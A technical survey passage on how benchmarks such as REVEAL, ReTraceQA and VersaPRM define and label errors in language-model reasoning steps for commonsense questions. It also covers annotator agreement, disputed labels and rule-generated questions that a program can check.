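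### Accepting only the supplied text

The simplest way to decide which facts count is to accept only those provided with the question. The grading prompt in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given context, lists information absent from that context as an error. This rule makes sense for questions about a contract, where outside knowledge may be irrelevant or wrong. But it would fail both sound derivations for the upholstery question at their first line, since the question doesn't include the facts that the sun heats cars or that black seats get painfully hot.

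Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, apply a similar rule to questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Each step has to express a single *triple*, two things and a relation between them, such as (ecru, is a shade of, beige). The passages must support both things and the relation. Their verifier, a language model, checks for errors in a fixed order:

1. The step loops back or has no connection to the path so far.
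2. The passages don't support the things or the relation it names.
3. The relation is wrong, even though the passages mention the things.
4. The steps are individually fine but don't lead to the right answer.

This rule is strict even where documents are available. Kwon and colleagues had a language model extract triples from each question's passages, then search for a path to the official answer. The search found no path for 3.1% of the validation questions in HotpotQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue. Some of those failures may be extraction errors, but others occur because the passages leave out relations, and an everyday question with no passages could never pass.

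### Judging facts and inferences separately

REVEAL is a dataset built for questions that need outside knowledge. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected 1,002 answers from three language models, with 3,360 steps in all. The questions come from StrategyQA and three other sets, which cover linked facts, sports and rough numerical estimates. Annotators judge each step in this order:

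1. *Relevance.* Does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step doesn't count against the trace.
2. *Step type.* Does the step bring in a fact that needs an outside source (an *attribution step*), draw an inference from earlier steps (a *logical step*), or do both?
3. *Attribution.* If the step brings in a fact, does a Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or leave it unsupported? Annotators look at up to three paragraphs.
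4. *Logical correctness.* If the step draws an inference, does it follow from the question and the steps before it? After a logical error, this label is undefined for later inferences.

When a step both states facts and makes an inference, annotators judge each part assuming the other is correct.

One example question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The trace lists 39.53 million people for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and its final answer is Texas. The Texas figure is about ten million too high, so that step is factually wrong. The comparison is still logically correct, because 39.53 is more than 39.24. A reader who saw only the logic labels would miss the error that led to the wrong answer. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call a trace correct only if every fact has full support and every inference follows.

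Only 200 of the 1,002 traces met that standard, mainly because of the facts: 77.3% of traces had a step without full support, while 18.5% had a logical error. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The 77.3% figure also overstates how often the facts were wrong, because some unsupported steps were true. Of the fact-stating steps, 38.6% were unsupported. The researchers looked into 40 of these and found that 21 were true, so a rule that treated "unsupported" as "wrong" would have failed those 21 steps.

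For 13 of the 21, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed more knowledge to connect it to the step, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. Checking a fact against a source is therefore also an inference that can have unstated premises, so it still requires common sense.

### Misinterpretation, hallucination and reasoning errors

In ReTraceQA, Molfese and colleagues put each first error into one of three categories, which annotators consider in this order:

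- A *misinterpretation* misreads the question, the options or an earlier step. One question asks why someone would take a bus to work, and "commute" is the right option. A model rejects it on the grounds that the question isn't about what a bus is used for.
- A *hallucination* brings in knowledge that is false or unverifiable, such as the claim that a bowling alley is not the typical place to throw a ball at pins.
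- A *reasoning error* draws a bad conclusion from good facts. For example, a model says correctly that salt lowers the freezing point of water, then infers that ice will form more easily.

The order determines which label an error gets, but not whether the step is wrong. A sound step is not an error even if it is redundant or long-winded, which is consistent with how REVEAL treats irrelevant steps.

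The order does not settle every case. An annotator of the upholstery trace still has to decide whether the sentence about ecru and heat states a fact or draws a conclusion. REVEAL's question about step type at least makes that decision explicit.

ReTraceQA is stricter than REVEAL about unverifiable claims because it counts them as errors, whereas REVEAL distinguishes "unsupported" claims from "contradictory" ones. How strict this is in practice depends on what annotators accept as verification, and the guidelines don't name a source. The annotators had the question, the official answer and sometimes supporting facts from the original dataset, and presumably relied on what they knew or could look up for everything else. "A black seat in the sun gets painfully hot" would pass easily, while a true but obscure claim might not.

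Hallucinations made up 41.9% to 62.5% of the errors, depending on the question set, and reasoning errors made up 27.9% to 35.4%. REVEAL shows a similar pattern. So in everyday questions, what counts as support for a fact probably affects more labels than how inferences are tested.

### GOOD, OK and BAD

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, wrote definitions for a different purpose, which was to train a PRM for subjects such as law, biology and philosophy. They had a language model label the training traces, using instructions that describe three kinds of step.

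| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GOOD | Correct, easy to check, fits the steps before it and takes a reasonable direction |
| OK | Correct and easy to check, but redundant or only a little help |
| BAD | Incorrect, hard to check, off-topic, or leading to a dead end or in a circle |

"Easy to check" means that a grader can confirm the claim with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick look at a reference. A true claim that takes a long search to confirm is labeled BAD. This limit helps with commonsense questions because it gives graders a reason to accept "ice melts in the sun" without a citation and to reject an obscure, uncited statistic.

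Other parts of the definitions conflict. A GOOD step may head in the wrong direction if the approach is logical, but a step that leads to a dead end is BAD. A redundant step is OK and an irrelevant one is BAD, but a stray true remark could be either. These cases matter because Zeng and colleagues merge GOOD and OK into a single "correct" label for training, which leaves only the boundary between OK and BAD, where the definitions are vaguest.

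The instructions also say that a GOOD step can correct an earlier mistake. But the labelling model reports only the first BAD step, and the researchers discard everything after it, so the correction never reaches the training data. Lee and Hockenmaier see a related problem in newer models' long traces, where a model often writes something wrong and then takes it back. Existing metrics still give the withdrawn step a low score. Graders should decide in advance whether a withdrawn step counts as an error. The question comes up more often in everyday reasoning than in mathematics, because new facts can properly overturn a sound conclusion.

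### Comparing a trace with a reference derivation

All of these definitions judge the step itself. The alternative is to write a good derivation beforehand and check whether the trace follows it. Three datasets provide such reference derivations, each in a different form.

In StrategyQA, the reference is a list of smaller questions. Geva and colleagues break "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into three: where penguins usually live, what makes that habitat suitable, and whether Miami has all of those conditions. A trace can follow these questions in order and answer each one falsely, so matching it to the reference would confirm its plan but not its facts. Geva and colleagues also accept that a question can have many valid strategies, so a sound trace can fail to match. For example, someone might reason that wild penguins live almost entirely in the southern hemisphere, that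 Miami is in the northern, and that a few zoo penguins don't make the sight common.

EntailmentBank, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), contains 1,840 complete derivations that trained annotators built as trees for grade-school science questions. A tree starts from known facts and combines them, usually two at a time, into intermediate conclusions that lead to the answer. A combination counts as valid if a person would typically infer the conclusion from its premises, a standard looser than formal logic and closer to how people judge everyday steps. The automatic scoring is much stricter, because it treats the annotators' tree, allowing for reordering, as the only valid one.

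Suppose the reference for the upholstery question combines three facts in one step: pale seats stay cooler, ecru is the palest colour, and cooler seats are more comfortable in a desert. A model might first combine the first two into "an ecru seat stays coolest" and then add the third. Both versions use the same facts and reach the same conclusion, but Dalvi and colleagues' metric gives the model's version 100% for the facts and 0% for the steps.

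Dalvi and colleagues measured how much this matters by rating 50 generated trees by hand. People judged 58% of the trees entirely correct, whereas the automatic comparison with the reference passed about 35%. Fifty trees are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is large. It appeared even though the model received exactly the facts that the reference used, which makes a match more likely. In their hardest task, where the model draws on a large collection of facts, they removed sentences resembling the reference facts so that a rival tree would be difficult to build. Nobody can remove such alternatives from a model's general knowledge. If the reference were based on one of the two sound upholstery derivations, matching against it would count nearly all of the other as wrong.

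References can also be wrong. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 human-written derivations from P-FOLIO, a set of formal logic problems in plain English. They had a language model translate each step into logic and used the solver Z3 to test whether the step followed from the premises its author cited. Only 202 derivations (52.3%) passed at every step. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 had incomplete citations and followed once Z3 had all the premises of the problem. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 human reasoning errors, 11 bad translations and 7 mistakes in the dataset.

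Rechecking rescued those 191 steps because a logic problem has a full set of premises to check against, which an everyday question lacks. If an author leaves a premise out of a reference derivation for the upholstery question, a grader can only guess what it was.

mSCoRe, the third dataset, has the narrowest idea of a step. Ngo and colleagues define an *atomic reasoning step* as a single thought that can't be divided without losing its meaning and that mainly uses one skill, such as deductive or temporal reasoning. An ideal path has as few of these steps as possible, none of them redundant, and each one eliminates at least one answer option. The memory-based upholstery derivation nearly fits, since it goes through black, navy and red in turn. The physics derivation doesn't. Its first two lines are about sunlight and pale surfaces, and they eliminate nothing until the third line names the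 palest colour. On a yes-or-no question, only one step can eliminate an option, so any longer trace would fall short of the ideal.

Ngo and colleagues compare their reference paths, which a language model wrote, with other traces by the number of steps and the mix of skills. They don't use the references to mark individual steps. OpenAI's o1 used about three steps however complex the question was, while the references grew longer with complexity. This could mean that o1 reasoned too little or that the references contain more steps than the questions need, but the step counts don't show which.

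### True steps that do no work

A rule that accepts any step with supported facts and a sound inference avoids these problems. It accepts both upholstery derivations and the regrouped tree, but it also accepts steps that don't contribute to the answer.

Repetition is the clearest case, since every sentence follows from itself. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that 41% of the invalid ones merely repeated an input as the conclusion. They counted these as failures, but a purely logical test would pass them. In another experiment, a model wrote whole trees without being given any facts. About 35% were valid and had real content. Roughly a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly restated the question and answer. Accepting those too would have raised the pass rate to about 51% without any better reasoning.

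Counting idle steps as correct doesn't affect the first-error F1, because an idle step then can't be the first error. It does affect a score based on the share of correct steps, because a model could raise that share by padding its traces with true but unhelpful statements. Labelling idle steps wrong would fix the padding problem, but a grader would then report errors in traces that contain no mistakes. It is better to record usefulness separately, as REVEAL does with relevance.

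### One trace under five rules

Suppose the question is: "Sam leaves a bowl of ice cream on a picnic table at noon in July. Will it still be frozen at two o'clock?" The expected answer is no, and a model writes:

1. July afternoons are usually warm.
2. Ice cream contains milk and sugar.
3. On a warm day, a bowl of ice cream melts in about half an hour.
4. So the ice cream will have melted by two o'clock, and the answer is no.

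Most readers would object only to the second line, which is pointless. For the matching rule, suppose the reference consists of three questions: how warm a July afternoon is, at what temperature ice cream melts, and whether the first temperature is higher. The table shows the result each rule would probably give, though graders could dispute some entries.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | First error |
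|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text only, as in *GRACE* | Error | Error | Error | Error | Step 1 |
| REVEAL | Partly supported | Irrelevant, no penalty | Unsupported | Correct | Step 1 |
| ReTraceQA | Correct | Correct | Correct, or unverifiable | Correct | None, or step 3 |
| VersaPRM | GOOD | OK or BAD | GOOD, or hard to check | GOOD | None, step 2 or step 3 |
| Match with the reference | Match | No match | No match | Match | Step 2 |

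REVEAL reaches its verdict on step 1 because it requires full support. A Wikipedia paragraph about July would probably mention that it is a winter month in the southern hemisphere, so it would support the step only in part. People know things like step 3 from experience, and encyclopedias seldom record them. Step 3 also fails against the reference, but for a different reason. The reference gives a melting temperature, while the trace gives a melting time, which answers the question just as well.

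The five rules put the first error at step 1, 2 or 3, or find none, even when applied to the same facts about ice cream. Two evaluations that used different rules could therefore report very different first-error scores for the same judge model.

### A rule for everyday questions

No published rule fits everyday questions as it stands, but parts of them combine well. A grader can mark a step correct if it meets these conditions:

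1. It reads the question and the earlier steps correctly.
2. Each fact it states is in the question, is common knowledge, or has support in a source that the graders agreed on beforehand.
3. Its conclusion is the most plausible one given the question, those facts and the earlier steps, and any premise it leaves out is one that readers would readily supply and accept.

Graders should label facts and inferences separately, so that they can mark the comparison in the Texas trace as sound even though its population figure is wrong. The first error is the earliest step that fails any condition. Graders should note idle steps but not penalize them.

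Step 2 of the flawed upholstery trace is false, and so is the premise it would need as a conclusion. It therefore fails this rule whether a grader reads it as a fact or as a conclusion.

The rule leaves three choices to whoever runs the evaluation. One is how typical a generalisation has to be. If it had to hold without exception, "July afternoons are usually warm" would fail because July is winter in Australia, and most commonsense traces would fail too. It is more practical to require that the generalisation hold in the situation an ordinary reader would picture from the question. Step 1 would then become an error if the question put Sam in Melbourne. The same standard covers rough figures such as "about half an hour", but a false figure is still an error even if it supports the right answer, as "ice cream melts in ten seconds" does.

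Graders also need to agree on sources. They can accept claims that nearly every adult would accept without looking them up, and check the rest against a named reference work. It makes sense to name a whole work rather than particular passages, because people often find evidence for the same step in different places. When Geva and colleagues had several workers find Wikipedia evidence for the same step, the paragraphs they chose overlapped by an average of only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pages by 0.69. For 88.3% of the questions, at least one worker found evidence for every step, so Wikipedia covers most of what StrategyQA needs. It probably covers less of what people learn from everyday experience, such as handling ice cream. If a claim remains unconfirmed after a fixed amount of searching, labeling it "unverified" is safer than labeling it "false", because about half of the unsupported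 steps in the REVEAL sample were true. The evaluator can then report results with and without counting those steps as errors.

The hardest choice is which omissions to allow. EntailmentBank's annotators tried to include everything a young child would need. By that standard, step 4 omits a premise, that two hours is longer than half an hour. Experts disagree even about very simple premises. Lee and Hockenmaier cite "A part of something is present in that something", which EntailmentBank's annotators treated as necessary and another group of researchers did not. For everyday questions, an adult reader is a more natural standard than a child. An omission is acceptable if nearly any adult would fill the gap with the same premise and believe it.

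Which premises the model can leave unstated depends on the question. Suppose the model had left out step 3 and gone straight from a warm July afternoon to melted ice cream at two o'clock. Almost everyone would supply the missing premise, that ice cream melts within two hours on a warm day, so the shorter trace is fine. If the question had asked about ten past twelve, people would disagree about how much had melted, so the model would have to state how fast ice cream melts.

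## Collecting human labels and handling disagreement

People applying a rule like this to hundreds of traces on other subjects won't all apply it the same way. Projects that collect step labels mostly work in the same order. They choose questions, sample traces from several models, split the traces into steps, label each step, measure how well the labels agree, and decide what to do with the disputed cases.

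The teams that built ReTraceQA and REVEAL made different choices at almost every stage. Molfese and colleagues describe ReTraceQA as the first benchmark for evaluating small language models' reasoning traces on commonsense tasks. This is true only because the claim is limited to small models, since REVEAL, released in 2024, already had step labels for larger models' answers to StrategyQA questions.

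### Choosing questions and sampling traces

For ReTraceQA, Molfese and colleagues started with 3,334 questions: 1,221 from CommonsenseQA, 926 from QASC, 687 from StrategyQA and 500 from OpenBookQA. Seven models of up to 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families, answered every question, producing 23,338 traces. The researchers then sampled 2,779 traces, each on a different question, aiming to balance the models and the numbers of right and wrong final answers.

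Balancing gives a scorer plenty of errors to find, but the share of flawed traces in the benchmark is then not the rate at which these models make mistakes. Using one trace per question keeps a bad question from spoiling several items, but it rules out comparing two derivations of the same answer, such as the two for the ecru seat. In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues had all three of their models answer the same quarter of the questions, which makes such comparisons possible.

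The choice of questions also affects how easy the labelling is. REVEAL includes questions that call for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, because the facts are hard to look up. *GRACE* has annotators check steps against a supplied passage, and its researchers kept only questions that a model judged answerable from that passage. This filter removed 65% of one set of exam questions and 52% of another, and few everyday questions would pass it.

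### Splitting traces into steps

Molfese and colleagues split traces at blank lines, or at single line breaks if a trace had no blank lines. They found that commonsense traces already fall into self-contained steps, so they skipped the re-division that Zheng and colleagues needed for mathematics. Their traces average about seven or eight steps. Jacovi and colleagues treated every sentence as a step and got an average of 3.4 steps from models that had been shown short worked examples to imitate.

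*TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what a step is, and lists four common ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers that the model inserts as it writes, or by asking a model to do the splitting. Blank lines are the most popular choice, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that they can fall in the middle of a list of cases, so it splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. In mathematics, blank lines also often separate an explanation from its equation. *StepWiser* (2025) addresses this by training a model to mark off complete steps as it writes, which also leaves fewer steps to label. Lee and Hockenmaier add that a model's formatting depends heavily on the texts used to tune it, so the same rule can give large steps for one model and small ones for another.

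The flawed upholstery trace shows how the way a trace is split into steps can affect scoring. Its second paragraph reads "Ecru is very light, almost white. It would not reflect much heat." The first error is in step 2 if each paragraph is a step, but in step 3 if each sentence is a step, because the true statement about ecru then becomes step 2. A judge model that read the paragraph version and answered "step 2" would be marked wrong against sentence-level labels, even though it had found the right fault. The labels and the scorer must therefore use the same split.

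Sentences make it easier to separate facts from inferences, but they often depend on the sentences around them. "It would not reflect much heat", for example, is unclear unless the reader knows what "it" refers to. Jacovi and colleagues had a model replace such pronouns with what they referred to before searching for evidence. Any rewriting by a model needs to be checked. The model that re-divided the ProcessBench solutions was meant only to insert breaks, but it altered the content of under 0.5% of them.

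### Two ways to organise the labelling

Three of ReTraceQA's authors labelled its traces. All three had doctoral-level backgrounds in computer science or linguistics. They could see the official answer as they worked and could mark a whole item as invalid.

Annotators who see the official answer work faster and catch some errors they would otherwise miss. But their labels also depend on that answer, because under the guidelines, ruling out the correct option is a reasoning error even when the steps before it are valid. Suppose a model chooses black upholstery because desert nights are cold. An annotator who knows the answer is ecru has to find an error somewhere, while one who doesn't know might accept the argument. Annotators are instructed to judge the reasoning and not just the final answer, but that can't fully remove the influence of knowing the answer.

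For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues collected five labels per item from a pool of 13 annotators. They split the work into two tasks because judging logic and checking sources require different kinds of attention. Annotators read the whole trace in the logic task but saw only a single factual step in the attribution task, where they skipped the third Wikipedia paragraph if an earlier one fully supported or contradicted the step.

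Annotators also wrote a short justification for each label, which let the researchers see when two people had chosen the same label for different reasons. The researchers ran three pilot rounds before the main collection. Labelling each of the 4,207 steps took 300 to 600 seconds. If that was the time for one annotator, five labels per step would take between 1,750 and 3,500 hours in total.

A pilot can show which labels are worth paying for. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators label 18 solutions to hard physics questions. The average agreement between pairs of annotators depended greatly on what they had to decide:

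| Decision | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step has the first error, within one step? | 0.643 |
| Which step has the first error, exactly? | 0.434 |

The pilot also asked for a coherence rating and an error type. The researchers dropped both questions because annotators gave the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time, which made it almost uninformative, and about three quarters of the error types fell into two categories. The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and abandons it. The researchers adopted the rule that abandoning an approach is not an error, but a false claim made while trying it is. That rule would also suit everyday traces, where a model may reasonably withdraw a conclusion.

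### The error mix in ReTraceQA

The annotators marked 358 of the 2,779 sampled items as invalid, which left 2,421. The errors in the flawed traces divide as follows.

| Question set | Traces kept | Items removed | Hallucination | Reasoning error | Misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 899 | 238 | 41.9% | 34.0% | 24.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 428 | 20 | 46.7% | 34.7% | 18.6% |
| QASC | 464 | 46 | 47.5% | 35.4% | 17.1% |
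| StrategyQA | 630 | 54 | 62.5% | 27.9% | 9.6% |

Hallucinations are the most common error in every dataset, most clearly in StrategyQA, whose questions often depend on encyclopedic facts. Misinterpretation occurs most often in CommonsenseQA and least often in StrategyQA, probably in part because StrategyQA has no answer options to misread. Misinterpretation includes referring to options that don't exist and choosing several options when the question asks for one.

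These percentages cover only the first error in each trace, so they don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs overall. They also depend on the order in which annotators consider the categories. Molfese and colleagues don't report agreement on the categories separately. The physics pilot is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between question sets.

### Measuring agreement

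The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. This can be high by luck. If nearly all steps are correct, two people who approve almost everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also allows missing labels.

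Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators label 100 steps and agree on 90. If each marks 50 steps as wrong, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks only 5 steps as wrong, with no overlap, $p_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. In the second case, the 90% agreement comes entirely from steps that both annotators marked as correct.

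In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a project on reasoning about audio, annotators agreed on 88–97% of cases for criteria such as whether the reasoning was valid, but kappa and alpha were near zero because almost every case had the same label. The researchers understandably relied on raw agreement for these criteria, but high raw agreement doesn't show that annotators can spot the rare bad case. An evaluator should report the raw agreement, the coefficient and the number of items with each label.

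### Why 0.84 and 0.49 are not comparable

ReTraceQA's Fleiss's kappa was 0.84, which is very high by the usual standards. REVEAL's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. The two projects measured different things, so these figures don't show that ReTraceQA's labels are much better.

| | ReTraceQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the first error and name its category | Label every step, with facts and logic separate |
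| Annotators | Three of the authors | A pool of 13, with the authors adding about 5% of labels |
| Material | Question, options, official answer, sometimes supporting facts | Question and trace, or a step and Wikipedia paragraphs |
| Labels per item | Three on a sample of 100 | Usually five throughout |
| Unclear cases | Faulty questions removed | Apparently still included in the agreement figures |

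Most of these differences would tend to raise the ReTraceQA figure. ReTraceQA's annotators wrote the guidelines together, knew the official answers and could remove questions that had no clear answer. REVEAL's annotators had to make finer distinctions, such as whether a paragraph supports a claim fully or only partly. About 85% of the logical steps in the main part of REVEAL are correct, and this imbalance lowers alpha for any given level of raw agreement.

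Other projects show how much the set-up can affect agreement. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people agreed on more than 95% of error positions, but only in an audit of traces on which two models had already agreed. *GRACE* instead chose test traces on which three model judges disagreed. Its human annotators still reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error. They could see all the relevant text, which probably helped, and they too could reject unsuitable traces.

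At the low end of agreement, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 for two people labelling the traces of reasoning models and 0.15 for those of ordinary models. A revised labelling scheme raised these values to 0.48 and 0.19. There is no single level of agreement that a good project on everyday reasoning should expect to reach.

The agreement score of 0.84 is good evidence that three colleagues can apply shared guidelines consistently to screened questions, but weak evidence about whether strangers would accept the same steps without seeing the answer. It also comes from 100 traces, and a single annotator appears to have labelled most of the others.

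### Why REVEAL's annotators disagreed

Jacovi and colleagues counted a step as disputed if fewer than three of its five annotators chose the same label. They then recorded possible causes of the disagreement over these steps. The table lists the main causes, and a step can have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | Factual steps (199) | Logical steps (52) |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge or everyday inference | 26% | 15% |
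| Boundary between two labels | 24% | – |
| Specialised knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Approximate figure stated as exact | 13% | – |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | – |
| Different time frames | 10% | 2% |
| Calculation or units | – | 42% |
| Bad inference in an earlier step | 1% | 29% |
| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23% |

The most common problem with factual steps was deciding how much background knowledge to assume. Some annotators took it for granted that a civil war takes place within one country, or that an animal with prey is a predator, while others accepted such premises only if the paragraph stated them. A rule about which premises annotators may supply would help, though they would still interpret it differently.

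Some of the other problems are easier to fix. Most disputes about label boundaries concerned "partly supported" and "unsupported", so an evaluator who only needs to know whether a fact has full support can merge those labels. The first-error task avoids disputes caused by a bad inference in an earlier step, because annotators stop at the first error. Calculations caused the most disputes about logic, but they probably came mostly from the estimation questions and would be rare in a set like CommonsenseQA. Unclear references would still cause disputes. In one case, a step said that Jonathan Nolan directed *Westworld*, which could mean the film or the television series.

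Missing evidence is a separate difficulty, because annotators can agree that a true step has no support. Besides the 13 true steps whose paragraphs required further knowledge, Jacovi and colleagues found seven whose paragraphs were irrelevant. One of these paragraphs was irrelevant because the search failed to identify "Brown" as the basketball player Jaylen Brown. One more step made two claims, and its paragraph supported only one.

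Better searching would help with some of these. But one true step in the sample is that cricketers don't kick field goals, and it is hard to imagine a paragraph written to state that. For everyday questions, annotators need permission to accept common knowledge as well as a better search engine.

### Discarding and settling disputed cases

Jacovi and colleagues put the 224 answers with at least one disputed step, 18% of the total, in a separate set called REVEAL-Open. They published all five labels for every step in both sets. Keeping the disputed answers is better than deleting them, since other researchers can still study the hard cases.

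Discarding every trace with a disputed step removes a larger share of long traces than of short ones. Only about 6% of REVEAL's steps were disputed. If each step is independently disputed with probability $d$, a trace of $K$ steps is kept with probability $(1-d)^K$. With $d = 0.06$ and 3.4 steps, about 19% of traces are discarded, close to the real figure. With eight steps, as in many ReTraceQA traces, it would be 39%. An evaluator with long traces should set aside only the disputed steps or disputed first errors and keep the rest of the trace.

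The usual alternative is *adjudication*, in which another person settles the dispute. In *GRACE*, a fifth annotator decides after talking to the two who disagreed. *AudioProcessBench* brings in a third person and discards the trace only if all three disagree. In *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked three crowd workers to answer each question about everyday events. Fleiss's kappa was 0.445, and the researchers checked and corrected the low-agreement answers themselves.

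Adjudication keeps disputed items in the dataset, but it can leave important labels resting on one person's judgment. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, the lead author settled the labels of 42 of the 237 traces, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but a flawed argument. Step labels are most useful for those 24 traces, because answer scoring misses their flaws.

### What is lost with the ambiguous questions

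ReTraceQA's "invalid" tag covers questions with unreadable grammar, a wrong official answer, two equally good options, or no unique answer. Removing a question with a wrong official answer is clearly right. Removing one with two good answers is less clearly right, because its wording may be fine and people may reason about it well in more than one way.

The removals may also have changed the mix of traces. Molfese and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, but the finished benchmark has 1,451 right and 970 wrong. Unless the original sample was already unbalanced, most of the 358 removed traces must have had wrong answers. That would make sense, since a model is more likely to miss the official answer when the question is faulty or has another good option. Some of those traces may have contained reasonable arguments for an unofficial answer. A judge model that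 rejects every argument for an unofficial answer would lose no points for doing so on the remaining questions.

The answer format can also hide disagreement. When Palta and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of each option separately, alpha was 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA. When people saw all the options and picked the best, alpha was 0.66 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because the scales differ. Still, people can agree that ecru is the best of four colours while disagreeing about how bad red would be. Judging a step is more like rating one option alone, so high agreement on a question's answer does not guarantee high agreement on the steps that lead to it.

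### Keeping the spread of judgments

*Human label variation* is disagreement among annotators that reflects real differences in interpretation or outlook. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish it from annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. They argue that preserving this variation is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), and they want datasets to include each annotator's labels. They focus mainly on preference data, where people say which of two responses they like better. Their argument applies only partly to reasoning steps, because some steps, such as "Ice cream melts in ten seconds", are false however many annotators accept them. Annotators can still reasonably disagree about steps such as "red would be bearable".

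An evaluator can separate labelling mistakes from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to check each other's reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset that does this for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators first labelled 500 items and explained their choices, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if nobody accepts its explanation, while an item probably allows two different labels if both have accepted explanations. Running the second round only on disputed steps would keep the cost down.

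Once an evaluator decides to keep the variation, the scoring has to change too. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in which systems predicted the whole distribution of human labels, or the labels of particular annotators. One way to score a predicted distribution is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted share $q_k$ and the human share $p_k$ of each label:

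$$D = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose three of five people accept the step "ice cream melts in about half an hour" and two reject it. A judge model that gives 60% to "correct" has a distance of 0 from the human labels, and one that gives 95% has a distance of 0.7. The two judges would look equally good if scored against the majority label. One entrant in the competition found that averaging several predictions or taking a vote helped reliably, while best-of-N sampling did not transfer well from mathematics.

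The way annotators give their answers also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced choice*, where a person must pick one label, with *response sets*, where they select every label they find reasonable. Under forced choice, someone who thinks a step could fairly count as correct or incorrect has to pick one, and a model in the same position may pick the other. In a test on toxic comments with five commercial models, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for this. The figure would probably differ for reasoning steps, but adding an "either is reasonable" option takes little effort.

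A few annotators give a very imprecise estimate of how opinion is distributed. If three out of five accept a step, the share of the wider population that accepts it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nguyen and colleagues had an average of 23 ratings per statement, which would be far too expensive to collect for every step. Their method is more practical for a short list of disputed premises. They score a model on how often it agrees with the majority about a statement and how often it correctly predicts the majority's view, so they don't need an official answer.

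For most evaluations, a sensible compromise is to have three people label each trace without seeing the official answer, then run a second round on the first errors they dispute. The evaluator can correct any labeling mistakes found in the second round and keep the traces that are still disputed as a separate test set, with every label attached. The evaluator can then score a judge model by first-error F1 on the agreed traces, and by the distance between its label distribution and the annotators' on the disputed ones. A single combined score would not show whether the model had missed a clear error or taken a side in a reasonable dispute.

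## Writing spatial, temporal and causal questions whose steps a program can check

Human labels are expensive, and annotators never resolve some of their disagreements. An evaluator can avoid both problems by generating questions from rules. A program makes up a small situation, states some facts about it in English and keeps the rules, so it can work out everything that follows from those facts. A step is correct if it holds in every arrangement of the situation that fits the stated facts.

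### A bus, a train and 726 arrangements

Suppose a program generates this question, with all times in whole minutes:

1. Nora's bus leaves the village between 9:00 and 9:10.
2. The ride to the station takes 30 to 40 minutes.
3. Nora walks straight from the bus to the platform, which takes at most 5 minutes.
4. Her train leaves at 10:00.

One example question is whether Nora will be on the platform before the train leaves. The bus has 11 possible departure times, the ride has 11 possible lengths and the walk has 6, so there are 11 × 11 × 6 = 726 combinations. The program can test a step by checking it against every combination.

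| Step | Arrangements in which it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The bus reaches the station by 9:50" | 726 | Correct |
| "The bus reaches the station after 9:35" | 600 | Error, because it need not be true |
| "The bus reaches the station at 9:55" | 0 | Error, because it can't be true |

Larger problems have too many arrangements to list, so a solver searches for one that fits the premises but makes the step false, as Z3 does in Kamoi and colleagues' logic problems.

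Two quite different derivations pass this test. One works forwards from the bus:

1. The bus leaves by 9:10, so it reaches the station by 9:50.
2. Nora is on the platform by 9:55.
3. That is before 10:00, so she is in time.

The other works backwards from the train:

1. If Nora gets off the bus before 9:55, she will be on the platform before 10:00.
2. If the bus leaves before 9:15, she will get off before 9:55.
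3. The bus leaves by 9:10, so she is in time.

Every line holds in all 726 arrangements, so the program accepts both derivations without needing a reference to compare them with.

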